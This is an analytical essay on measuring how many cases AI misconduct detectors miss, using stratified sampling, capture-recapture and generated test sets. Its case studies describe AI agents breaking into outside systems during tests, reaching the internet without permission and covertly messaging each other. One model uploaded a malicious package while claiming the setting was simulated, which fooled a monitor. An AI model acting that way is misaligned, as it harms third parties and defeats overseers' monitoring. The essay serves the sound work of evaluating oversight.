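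To check whether anyone had misused this access, Anthropic had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, scan every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which contractors deliberately try to get harmful output from a model. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

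This is good evidence about the 62 transcripts, but weaker evidence about the 378 red-teaming ones. Finding no concerning transcripts in a sample of 30 is compatible with as many as 34 among the 378, and the red-teaming label doesn't rule out misuse. Anthropic thought that a malicious person could probably have got hired by one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

The review of flagged transcripts doesn't show what the scan missed, and The Next Web mentions no review of unflagged ones. Because the staff confirmed no positives, recall is zero if the scan missed anything and undefined if it didn't. It is more useful to estimate how many cases of misuse the scan could have missed, though a random sample can do that only roughly. If staff had read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing, the upper limit of 0.1% would still have allowed for about 133,000 concerning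 exchanges. They would have had to read about four million to bring the limit below 100.

Anthropic had other reasons to think the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, including that most of the conversations were short. These reasons don't depend on the scan's recall, and they probably deserve more weight than the clean audit.

A sample can also represent only the traffic it was drawn from. The setting that turned off blocking on these platforms also turned off the recording of flagged traffic, so an audit of flags recorded during those eleven months would have included nothing from these platforms. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had thought. thezvi (2026) agrees that such gaps are the right thing to worry about in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the disclosure.

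### Reading more of the likelier cases

When a detector ranks cases reasonably well, many of the positives it misses should score just below the threshold. Reviewers can take advantage of this by dividing the unflagged cases into groups by score, called strata, and reading a larger share of the higher-scoring ones. They then scale up each stratum separately:

missed positives = sum over strata of (cases in the stratum × positives found / cases read)

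Suppose 9,000 of the unflagged sabotage transcripts score near the threshold and the other 990,000 score low. Reviewers read 1,000 of the near-threshold transcripts and find 20 positives, which implies 180 in that stratum. They read 2,000 of the low-scoring ones and find none. The estimate is therefore 180 missed positives and a recall of 600 / 780, or 77%.

Finding no positives in the sample of 2,000 is compatible with a rate of 0.15%, or about 1,480 positives among the 990,000 low scorers. Recall could then be as low as 600 / 2,260, or 26.5%, even if the estimate of 180 for the other stratum is exactly right. Allowing for error in that estimate would lower this limit further.

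If there were really 180 positives among the unflagged transcripts, a simple random sample of 3,000 would have found none 58% of the time, and the developers would have reported a lower limit of 38%. So stratified sampling has not improved the lower limit here. It has produced 20 real examples of missed sabotage, which the developers can study and use for a point estimate. To reduce the uncertainty about the low scorers, they would need to read more of them. If they read 16,500 in total and found no positives, the upper limit for that stratum would fall to 180, and the lower limit on recall would rise to about 62%.

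It is reasonable to worry about 1,480 positives among the low scorers, even though nobody has found any there, because a detector can give low scores to a whole type of sabotage that it doesn't recognise. Webber notes that when several systems have searched the same collection, the overlaps between their results make natural strata. For the sabotage detector, transcripts that a different detector flagged would be a good stratum to read heavily, because the two detectors may miss different types of sabotage.

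Importance sampling takes the idea further by giving each case its own probability of selection. Reviewers make *n* draws, and *p* is the probability that a given draw picks a given case. The inverse-probability estimator then adds up 1/*p* for each positive they find:

missed positives = (1/*n*) × sum of 1/*p* over the positives found

A positive that had a small chance of selection gets more weight in the estimate, because it represents many similar cases that the reviewers didn't draw. The estimate is right on average as long as every case has some chance of selection and the probabilities are known, even if the scores used to set those probabilities are poor.

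If each near-threshold transcript is 100 times as likely to be drawn as each low scorer, about 1,430 of 3,000 draws will be near the threshold and 1,570 will be low scorers. Each positive found near the threshold adds 6.3 to the estimate of missed positives, and each one found among the low scorers adds 630. If the reviewers find 29 positives near the threshold and none among the low scorers, they estimate 183 missed positives and a recall of 77%. Finding one positive among the low scorers as well would raise the estimate of missed positives to 813 and lower the estimated recall to 42%.

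Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. It estimates what share of users' views go to content that breaks a given rule. The sampling weight of each item is

weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

An item's selection probability is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk scores affect selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε lets even items with negligible risk scores enter the sample. If some items had no chance of selection, the estimate would leave out any violations among them, and no one could tell from the results.

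Raising γ brings more violations into the sample but makes the weights more uneven, so a few items can dominate the estimate. In the Pinterest team's simulations, this trade-off was manageable for γ between about 0.5 and 2 and much worse above that. The team recommends the smallest γ that produces enough positives. They also track an effective sample size, which falls as the weights become more uneven. By their formula, the 3,000 draws in the sabotage example have an effective sample size of about 1,600, close to the number of low-scoring items among them.

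Stratification can also be combined with importance sampling. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divided the cases into strata, gave each stratum its proportional share of the reviews, and used importance sampling within each one. They tested this on six datasets by estimating how often a model's predictions were wrong. They measured efficiency relative to simple random sampling, so an efficiency of 2 means that random sampling would need about twice as many labels for the same accuracy.

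On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the combined method reached an efficiency of about 9 with 100 labels. The gains on other datasets were smaller. On a breast-cancer dataset with 50 labels, the combined method reached 1.65, while importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, at 0.92. On credit defaults with 500 labels, the combined method reached 1.42. On another set of digits, importance sampling alone reached 3.44 and the combined method 2.20.

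These results are encouraging but don't transfer directly to recall for rare events. The lowest error rate in the six datasets was 0.44%, about twenty times the false omission rate of a sabotage detector that has missed 200 cases. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also warn that the gains can disappear when the sampling probabilities are badly matched to where the errors are. This is a particular danger when searching for missed positives, because the detector scored them too low, and sampling by those scores directs reviewers away from its worst mistakes. Sampling by a different model's scores, or by a mixture of both models' scores, would be safer.

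### Errors by the reviewers

All these calculations treat the reviewers' verdicts as correct. When positives are rare, even very careful reviewers can make the results badly wrong. Let θ be the true share of positives among the cases reviewed, *r* the share of positives that reviewers recognise, and *f* the share of negatives that they wrongly call positive. Then

measured share = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

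Suppose that θ is 0.1%, *r* is 90% and *f* is 0.5%. The measured share is 0.09% + 0.4995%, or about 0.59%, almost six times the true share. About 85% of the apparent positives are actually negatives, although the reviewers judge 99.5% of negatives correctly.

Reviewer errors can make estimated recall far too low. Suppose the sabotage detector has missed 200 positives, so its recall is 75%. If reviewers with these error rates read 3,000 unflagged transcripts, they will mark about 15 innocent transcripts as sabotage and will probably find at most one or two real cases. They will measure a false omission rate of about 0.52%, which implies 5,200 missed positives and a recall of 10%.

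In principle, the developers can correct for this by turning the formula around, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (measured share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

With the figures above, this gives back 0.1%. But it requires a very accurate value for *f*. An estimate of 0.4% for *f* would give a true share of 0.21%, and an estimate of 0.6% would give a negative number. To measure *f* to within 0.1 percentage points, the developers would need to test the reviewers on about 19,000 known negatives.

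Reviewing the apparent misses again is much easier, because there are only about 15 and several experts can read each one. If a second reviewer had the same error rate and made independent mistakes, both would mislabel only one negative in 40,000. In practice both will be wrong more often than that, because they will find the same transcripts confusing, and experts will disagree on some borderline cases. Under importance sampling, the apparent misses with low scores should be reviewed first, because one mistaken verdict there could reduce estimated recall from 77% to 42%. Similarly, when Dobi and colleagues' system raises an alert about a change in prevalence, they label the same items again and send experts the positives that most affect the result.

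Rechecking apparent misses can't recover positives that reviewers failed to recognise. If reviewers overlook 10% of positives in both the flagged and unflagged groups, the estimates of caught and missed positives both fall by 10%, so estimated recall doesn't change. But missed positives are likely to be subtler than caught ones, and reviewers who know that a case is unflagged may expect to find nothing. If they recognise every positive in the flagged group but only half of those in the unflagged group, a detector with 75% recall will appear to have 86%. Mixing the two groups and hiding which cases were flagged removes the effect of expectations, but subtler positives are still harder to recognise.

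Language models can make much larger samples affordable. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling content with a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human review, at similar quality. A model with a false positive rate of 0.1% could read 95,000 transcripts that the sabotage detector didn't flag, and would mark about 95 of them as sabotage even if none were. People could check those in a day or two. If none turned out to be sabotage, then by the table above, recall would be 95% or more, provided that the model detects the sabotage that the detector misses. To check that, the developers need some examples of missed sabotage, which they would have to find without relying on the model or the detector.

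## Testing against positives found by other routes

To test the sabotage detector's recall, its developers need cases that were found without using it, which it could have missed. Its own catches can't test recall, because it has flagged all of them by definition. An engineer might notice that an agent has disabled a test, or a security team might trace a strange login back to an agent. The developers can then check whether the detector had flagged the transcript.

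### Capture–recapture

Suppose staff report 20 cases of sabotage that they noticed in their own work, and the detector had flagged 15 of them. If staff are equally likely to notice flagged and unflagged cases, recall is about 15/20, or 75%. The detector's 600 confirmed catches are then about three-quarters of all sabotage cases, so the total is about 800 and the detector missed about 200.

Let *n*₁ be the number of positives the detector caught, *n*₂ the number the second route found, and *m* the number that both found. Then

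estimated recall = *m* / *n*₂

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some, tag and release them, and check what share of a second catch has tags. According to *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology with Applications to Pertussis and Pneumococcal Invasive Disease*, epidemiologists took an interest in it largely because they don't know the sensitivity (recall) of their disease-reporting systems.

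The recall estimate uses only the cases from the second route, so it works even if nobody has reviewed the detector's flags. The estimated total requires that review, because *n*₁ counts only confirmed positives. Using all 1,000 flags instead of the 600 confirmed cases would raise the estimated total from 800 to 1,333.

The second route can be very poor at finding sabotage without biasing the estimate of the detector's recall, but the estimate will be imprecise. Here staff noticed only 15 of the 600 cases the detector caught, or 2.5%. The exact 95% interval for recall, based on 15 out of 20, is 51% to 91%, which puts the total number of cases between about 660 and 1,180.

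*Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version of the formula, due to Chapman, that reduces the bias in small samples:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

95% interval = *N* ± 1.96 × √[(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) / ((*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2))]

For the sabotage detector, this gives a total of 788, with an interval of 607 to 968. This interval can seriously understate the uncertainty about missed cases. If the detector had flagged all 20 reported cases, *n*₂ − *m* would be zero, and the formula would give a total of exactly 600, with no uncertainty. But the exact lower limit on recall for 20 out of 20 is 86%, which leaves room for about 97 missed cases.

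### What the method assumes

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists four assumptions: the population doesn't change between the two captures, all its members have the same chance of capture, the captures are independent, and the matching between the two lists has no errors.

For a detector, the first assumption means that both routes had access to the same transcripts. If staff report sabotage on a system whose transcripts the detector never reads, the monitoring has failed, but the case can't be used to measure how well the detector judges the transcripts it does read. Matching reports to flags can also be difficult. A complaint that an agent wiped someone's files last week may fit several transcripts or none, and if the detector flagged the incident but nobody can match the complaint to that flag, it will look like a miss.

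Independence fails if an alert prompts someone to file a report. In *Legionnaires' disease*, a study of official notifications in Wallonia, Belgium, in 2012, the second list came from microbiologists who were also required to notify cases. This could have put the same patients on both lists, which would make the estimated number of cases too low and the notification system seem more complete than it was.

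Testing a detector against cases reported by staff can also underestimate its recall. If the detector blocks sabotage before it does any damage, staff will mostly notice the cases it missed. Even an excellent detector could then have flagged almost none of the cases they report.

### When both routes find the obvious cases

Two routes can be dependent even if they have no contact. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) explains that this happens when some individuals are easier than others to catch on both lists. Sabotage that a detector spots easily is probably also easy for staff to spot.

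Suppose there are 1,000 positives, 300 obvious and 700 subtle. The detector catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Staff report 10% of the obvious ones and 0.5% of the subtle ones.

| | Positives | Detector flags | Staff report | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 300 | 270 | 30 | 27 |
| Subtle | 700 | 70 | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| Total | 1,000 | 340 | 33.5 | 27.35 |

The estimated recall is 27.35 / 33.5, or 82%, but the true recall is 34%. The estimated total is 340 × 33.5 / 27.35, or about 416, so the developers would think they had missed 76 positives when they had missed 660. With ten times as many cases of each type, the interval would be narrower but the estimate would still be 82%.

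In general, if *p* is the detector's chance of catching a given positive and *q* is the chance that the second route finds it, then on average

estimated recall = true recall + covariance of *p* and *q* / mean of *q*

The covariance is positive when the two routes tend to find the same cases. In the example, the second term adds 48 percentage points.

If only one of the two routes is more likely to find some cases than others, the covariance is zero and the bias disappears. If staff had reported 3% of both types, they would have found nine obvious cases and 21 subtle ones. The detector would have flagged about 10 of those 30, which gives the correct recall of 34%. Reading a random sample of transcripts is also equally likely to find either type, but it finds very few positives when they are rare.

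Adding another biased route can give false reassurance. If customers report 20% of obvious cases and 1% of subtle ones, their reports also give a recall estimate of 82%. The developers would then have two separate sources that agree on the same wrong estimate.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that doctors are more likely to notify severe cases, which can make notification look more complete than it is. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review, strongly recommends using at least three sources, because checking whether two sources are dependent requires a third. The review found only one study that had used three databases.

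With three lists, the known cases fall into seven groups according to which lists they appear on. Analysts can use these groups to model dependence between pairs of lists, but they must still assume something about the eighth group, the cases on no list. For two lists, *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* repeats a warning that nobody can directly test independence or equal chances of capture.

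The method is still useful if the direction of the bias is clear. When both routes favour obvious cases, the estimate is a rough ceiling on recall. If the detector had flagged only eight of 20 staff-reported cases, its true recall would probably be below 40%. If it had flagged all 20, it might be very good, or it might only be good at finding what staff also notice.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

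OpenAI used a comparison of this kind when it described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, March 2026) reports that a detector built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session after it ends, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. The detector assigns a category and a severity level, and people review the suspicious cases. In five months it covered tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did.

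About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity. If there were at least 20 million trajectories, that is at most one in 20,000, so the workload for reviewers was manageable. But alerts are not confirmed positives, and many came from OpenAI's own staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour. The total can't be estimated because there is no count of confirmed natural positives to use as *n*₁.

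No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. By the rule of three, seeing no alarms in at least 20 million trajectories means the false alarm rate at that level is probably below one in six million. The absence of alarms is much weaker evidence that no agent was scheming, since a detector that could never recognise scheming would have given the same result. OpenAI has to construct cases that should trigger the highest level to find out whether it works.

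The detector also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is the only figure that tests recall on natural positives, and its strength depends on the number of reports, which Tarre doesn't give. With five independent reports, the exact lower limit on recall would be 55%, and with 59 it would be 95%. Either limit would apply only to the kind of case that employees report.

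The detector in the example above has a true recall of 34%, but an 82% chance of having flagged any one staff report. It would have flagged all of five reports 36% of the time, but all of 20 only about 2% of the time. So if a detector flagged every report in a long list, that would rule out recall as low as 34%, unless staff were even more inclined than in the example to report only the obvious cases.

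OpenAI's detector also found incidents that employees had not reported. This makes it more useful than relying on reports, and suggests that employees overlook a good deal. But we can't tell from this whether there are incidents that both the detector and employees miss. Scheming would be the most worrying of these, because an agent that hides its aims has reason to hide them from both. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how often the detector misses cases in open-ended real traffic.

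The last figure in the announcement concerns coverage. Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitoring, mostly in unusual or local setups. That is a small share of the traffic, but recall depends on the share of positives:

recall of the whole system = share of positives in monitored traffic × detector's recall on that traffic

The 0.1% also applied only to internal coding agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the detectors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests during which its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says such monitoring had focused on internal coding use rather than research work.

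People found the activity by other routes. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders responsible for the later response didn't learn how significant this was. On July 19, a security alert about unusual use of credentials led investigators to the agents. This was a missed positive for the monitoring of OpenAI's agents as a whole, but it didn't test the detector described in March, because that detector never read the transcripts.

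### Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts

In September 2026, Anthropic reported a much larger search, covering about 481 million transcripts, for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The scan "re-identified" four incidents and found no others of similar or greater severity.

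Anthropic knew about all four incidents before it began the scan, so they could be used to test the scan's recall. Incidents found only by the scan could not have been used this way. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* incorrectly reported that the scan had been needed to find them.

Anthropic found the first three incidents in July. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started reviewing 141,006 test runs two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and had identified the three by the next day. The review missed a batch of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access. Staff came across it in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a search of the batch revealed a fourth incident, from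 January. Anthropic widened the search to 481 million transcripts only after that.

The scan caught all four known positives. If they were independent, the exact lower limit on its recall would be 47%. Anthropic doesn't state whether it tuned the scan on any of them. If it had adjusted the scan until all four appeared, the result would show nothing about recall. If it had tuned the scan only on the fourth, which prompted the wider search, the other three would give a lower limit of 37%.

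Even without deliberate tuning, the four incidents had probably influenced the design. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside company, where a setup mistake had left internet access open. The first stage looked for internet access. A scan that recognised one of these incidents was therefore likely to recognise the others.

With the correlation of 0.8 assumed in the earlier example, the four incidents would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent positives, and the lower limit would fall to 8%. Counting the seven test runs instead of the incidents would give a lower limit of 65%, but that would overstate the result because four of the runs attacked the same company in the same exercise.

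Capture–recapture gives a misleadingly precise estimate here because the two routes were very similar. Both were searches by Anthropic for tests that had reached the internet. With *n*₁, *n*₂ and *m* all equal to four, the estimated total is four, and Chapman's interval has zero width. The victims didn't provide a separate route. When Anthropic published its report, it had reached two of the three organisations affected in the July cases, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

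The first stage also limited what the scan could find. Claude never reviewed the roughly 472 million transcripts with no apparent sign of internet access, so the scan could have missed misconduct that stayed inside a company's own network, however well the second stage worked. At OpenAI, for example, agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal software server in May, before they found a way to reach the internet through it.

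The scan makes it less likely that Anthropic overlooked many more incidents like these four, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of incident. The July review is a warning because it missed the one incident known to have been outside the transcripts it searched. Estimating how well that review judged the transcripts it read would not have revealed the gap.

### Detectors tested on incidents they did not find

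The incidents are a better test of detectors that Anthropic had built for other purposes and had not used to find them. Anthropic ran several such detectors on transcripts of the three July incidents. One was an offline monitor, a language model that reads transcripts afterwards, mainly to look for catastrophic sabotage. Another was "auto mode", which blocks dangerous actions by the coding tool Claude Code. The third was a group of detectors that stop users from getting help with cyberattacks.

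| Detector | Claude Mythos 5 incident | Claude Opus 4.7 incident | Internal research model incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack detectors | over 40% of turns flagged | over 40% of turns flagged | over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Offline monitor | about 1% of actions flagged | about 50% of actions flagged during the attack | incident flagged |

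The cyberattack detectors caught all three, but they were responding to the exercises themselves. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments) of each transcript, probably because the instructions described an attack, and they flagged many turns before the models reached the internet. They would presumably also flag a harmless run of the same exercise. Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much.

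Anthropic judged that the offline monitor would have caught two of the three incidents. The exact 95% confidence interval for its recall is 9% to 99%, so the recall estimate is almost useless. The reason it missed the third, the Mythos 5 incident, is much more informative. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation, and the monitor accepted this claim. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50% of actions instead of 1%.

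Removing the reasoning would not be a safe fix for every case. The monitor caught the internal research model's incident largely because the model had noticed the harm it caused and described it. Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed the incident without that description. The same kind of evidence can help a detector in one case and mislead it in another, as these two incidents show.

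An incident that developers have used to improve a detector can no longer give an unbiased test of the improved version. Anthropic plans to make its offline monitor more robust to this kind of reasoning, so catching the Mythos 5 incident afterwards would mainly show that the repair had worked. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke in. But OpenAI also used what it learned from the investigation to improve its detector's recall on the same behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, the incident is closer to a training example than a test. Even if the test were fair, one catch would support a lower limit of only 5% on recall.

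Developers can avoid this problem by running the existing detector on a new incident and recording the result before they change anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a suitable case. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so this incident didn't come from the setup error that caused the other four, and Anthropic learned of it without searching for it.

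## Testing with generated and planted positives

When there are too few real incidents to test a detector, developers can make almost any number of artificial positives. But it is hard to know whether a detector that catches these would also catch real incidents.

### Natural, elicited and generated positives

| Source | Example for the sabotage detector | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
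| Natural | During ordinary work, an agent disables a failing test to make its code look finished | Complete realism | Coverage: there are few cases, and only those that someone noticed |
| Elicited | Developers give a real agent a task it can't finish honestly, and it disables the test | More cases, with behaviour from a real system | Some realism, because the situation is staged |
| Generated | A language model writes a transcript in which an agent disables the test | Any kind of case, including kinds no system has yet shown | Most of the realism, because the generator invents the details |

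Elicited positives show only what current systems will do when provoked. An agent may also notice that a situation is staged and remark on it in its reasoning. Such remarks misled Anthropic's offline monitor in the Mythos 5 incident. They are probably more common in staged tests than in ordinary work, so a test set with many of them could make this monitor's recall look too low.

Generated positives are the only option for behaviour that no system has shown. But the generator writes every detail, from the file names to the agent's tone, so a detector trained on such text may learn to recognise the generator's writing instead of the offence.

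Developers can also plant positives, which means inserting them into real data to see whether the detector finds them. The planted cases can come from any of the three sources.

### Making a generated test set

Developers usually need five steps:

1. They write a definition of a positive that is precise enough to settle borderline cases.
2. They list the kinds of positive that the test should cover, varying the act, the setting and how openly the agent behaves.
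3. A language model writes cases of each kind.
4. A filter removes duplicates and cases that don't fit the definition.
5. People read a sample to check that the cases are positives and look plausible.

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses generated transcripts of scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues its own goals, to choose and tune detectors. Two pipelines each produced 1,000 transcripts from written descriptions of the behaviour. One refines its transcripts over several rounds, and the other simulates both the agent and its environment. The paper then tests the detectors on 7,500 transcripts from more realistic environments.

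The filter can inflate measured recall by removing cases the detector would miss. Suppose the generator writes 100 blatant cases of sabotage and 100 subtle ones, and the detector would catch 90 of the blatant cases and 20 of the subtle ones, a recall of 55%. If the filter is a language model that rejects anything it doesn't recognise as sabotage, it might keep 95 of the blatant cases and only 30 of the subtle ones. If those 125 cases include all 110 that the detector would catch, measured recall rises to 110/125, or 88%. Having people read the rejected cases as well as the accepted ones would reveal the problem.

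Comparing generated cases with real ones can also mislead. Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, studied methods that create extra examples of a rare class in tables of data such as patient records. Developers commonly check whether each new example's nearest neighbour in the real data is a positive. But many of these methods blend two real positives, so the nearest neighbour is often one of those two, and the new example passes almost automatically.

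The remedy is to give the generator half of the real data and compare its output with the other half. On three clinical datasets, the usual check passed 30, 14 and 19 of 91 methods, and the corrected check passed none. Where the team could compare both checks with real positives it had hidden, the usual check understated the share of invalid examples in 96–99% of the combinations tested.

Here, though, "invalid" only means that an example falls where negatives outnumber positives, and real positives are invalid at a similar rate when the two classes overlap. The result therefore doesn't show that the generated cases were unrealistic, only that comparing them with the generator's own source material proves little. When an event has no natural positives, developers have none to withhold and must rely on people's judgement of what a real case would look like.

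A generator may also fail to produce the cases it was instructed to produce. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) used an image model to generate chest scans for patients of a given sex, age group and COVID-19 status. The scans reflected COVID-19 status very clearly, and a separate model's predictions of sex matched the instructions at least 84% of the time. Another model's predictions of age group matched only 33–37% of the time, when guessing among the five groups would give 20%. Some of these mismatches may be the checking model's mistakes, but anyone who used these scans to report recall by age group would be relying on doubtful labels.

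### Recall for each kind of positive

A test on generated positives measures recall on the generator's distribution, the mix of cases it produces with the given instructions. If a detector flags 900 of 1,000 independently generated transcripts, the exact 95% interval for its recall on that distribution is 88% to 92%. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for differences between the generated transcripts and real sabotage. Generating more transcripts would narrow the interval but would not account for those differences.

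In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested a detector of intentional misalignment in AI agents. It couldn't review enough unflagged transcripts to measure recall directly, so it estimated recall on positives from several sources. It set the threshold so that the detector flagged 3 of 3,000 ordinary transcripts, or 0.1%. At that threshold, recall ranged from 0% to 85% depending on the source. Recall was 7% on METR's collection of natural cases of reward hacking, in which agents cheated to get a better score on their tasks.

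The threshold was based on only three flags, so the alert rate it produces is uncertain. The exact 95% interval for that rate on ordinary transcripts is 0.02% to 0.29%, so the detector might raise several times fewer or more alerts in use than the institute intended. A different threshold would also change every recall figure, but all the sources shared one threshold, so the choice of threshold can't explain why recall differed between them. Developers who had tested only on the easiest source would have reported a recall of 85%, although recall on the natural cases was 7%.

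A single figure for recall therefore depends on the mix of positives. If *r*ₖ is the detector's recall on kind *k*, and *w*ₖ is the share of real positives that belong to that kind, then overall recall is

*R* = Σ *w*ₖ × *r*ₖ

A test on generated positives can estimate each *r*ₖ, provided that the generated cases of each kind are as easy to detect as the real ones. It can't provide the weights, because the developers chose how many cases of each kind to generate. Take three kinds of positive with recalls of 85%, 40% and 7%:

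| Kind | Recall | Share of real positives, if most are easy | Share of real positives, if most are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 85% | 70% | 10% |
| Medium | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Hard | 7% | 10% | 70% |
| **Overall recall** | | **68%** | **21%** |

The detector is the same in both columns. Without information about the real weights, the formula only places recall between 7% and 85%.

The weights can also change after the test. If agents or attackers learn which kinds the detector catches, they may switch to the others, and overall recall will fall even though the three recall figures stay the same.

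Some real positives will belong to kinds that nobody thought to generate. Let *w*₀ be their share and *r*₀ the detector's recall on them. Then

*R* = Σ *w*ₖ × *r*ₖ + *w*₀ × *r*₀

where all the weights, including *w*₀, add up to 1. If 30% of real sabotage is of kinds missing from the list and the rest has the easier mix above, the first term is 0.7 × 68%, or 48%. The second could be anything from zero to 30 percentage points, so overall recall is between 48% and 78%. The lower end is the more cautious assumption, since a detector is often weakest on cases that its developers didn't imagine.

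Estimating *w*₀ requires real cases. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes a measure of coverage that illustrates why. An analyst finds the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the generated data, such as 95%, and then calculates what fraction of real cases fall inside it, which is impossible without any real cases.

A handful of natural positives can give a rough limit on *w*₀. If ten independent cases all belong to kinds on the list, the exact 95% upper limit is 26%. This limit is valid only if the developers wrote the list before they saw the ten cases. The limit is also subject to the usual bias of natural positives, because kinds that nobody imagined probably also go unnoticed.

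### How far apart real and generated recall can be

A mathematical bound links the two recalls. Let *P* be the distribution of real positives and *Q* the distribution of generated ones. The total-variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one set of cases:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = maximum over all sets *A* of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The cases that a detector flags form one such set. The probability of that set under *P* is the detector's recall on real positives, and its probability under *Q* is the recall on generated ones. The difference between the two recalls can't exceed the largest difference for any set, so

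|real recall − generated recall| ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

For a detector that catches 90% of generated positives, this gives:

| Total-variation distance | Possible recall on real positives |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 85% to 95% |
| 0.2 | 70% to 100% |
| 0.5 | 40% to 100% |
| 0.9 or more | 0% to 100% |

In the example with three kinds, suppose the generated cases of each kind are distributed exactly like the real ones and only the weights differ. The distance is then half the sum of the absolute differences in weight, (0.6 + 0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6. The two recalls, 68% and 21%, differ by 47 percentage points, which is within the limit of 60.

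Real and generated transcripts are likely to be much further apart than this. Transcripts are long, and small habits of wording or formatting can be enough to identify their source. With equal numbers of real and generated positives, the best possible accuracy in telling them apart is (1 + TV) / 2. So if a model can do this with 95% accuracy, the distance is at least 0.9, and the bound allows any recall from 0 to 1 for the detector in the table.

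Failing to tell them apart doesn't help much either, because a better model might succeed. Such tests can show that the distance is large, but they can't prove that it is small, which a guarantee about recall requires.

The measured recall can be accurate even when the distance is large. If all generated transcripts used one date format and all real ones used another, the distance would be 1, yet a detector that ignored dates could have the same recall on both. The bound allows for the worst possible detector, one that depends entirely on the difference. For a particular detector, it is enough to compare the distributions of its scores on real and generated positives, but developers with enough real positives to do that could measure recall directly.

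### What real data a generated test still needs

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, tried to do better by combining generated data with a small set of real labelled cases. They divide the space of possible cases into regions and compare the model's errors on generated and real cases in the same region. Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the true error rate:

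true error ≥ (√(*E* − ε − *B* + *D*) − √*D*)²

*E* is the error rate on the generated cases, and ε is the average difference in error between generated and real cases in the same region. *B* and *D* are allowances for chance. With many generated cases, *D* is negligible and the limit is roughly *E* − ε − *B*.

If all the cases are positives, the error rate is the share that the detector misses. A lower limit on that rate gives an upper limit on recall, so the theorem could show that recall is low but not that it is high. Hoang Thanh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no computable upper limit on error.

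The theorem also requires generated cases to fall into each region as often as real cases do, which is the problem of unknown weights again. The team assumes that a good generator gets these proportions approximately right.

A second theorem, for unlimited data, bounds the gap between a model's error on real data and its error on generated data by a distance between the two distributions. This distance counts only differences that affect the model's errors, so a different date format wouldn't matter to a detector that ignores dates. But the theorem bounds an average that weights each region by how often generated cases fall in it. The paper argues that this average matches the true error as the regions shrink, but in general that holds only if generated cases fall in each region as often as real cases do.

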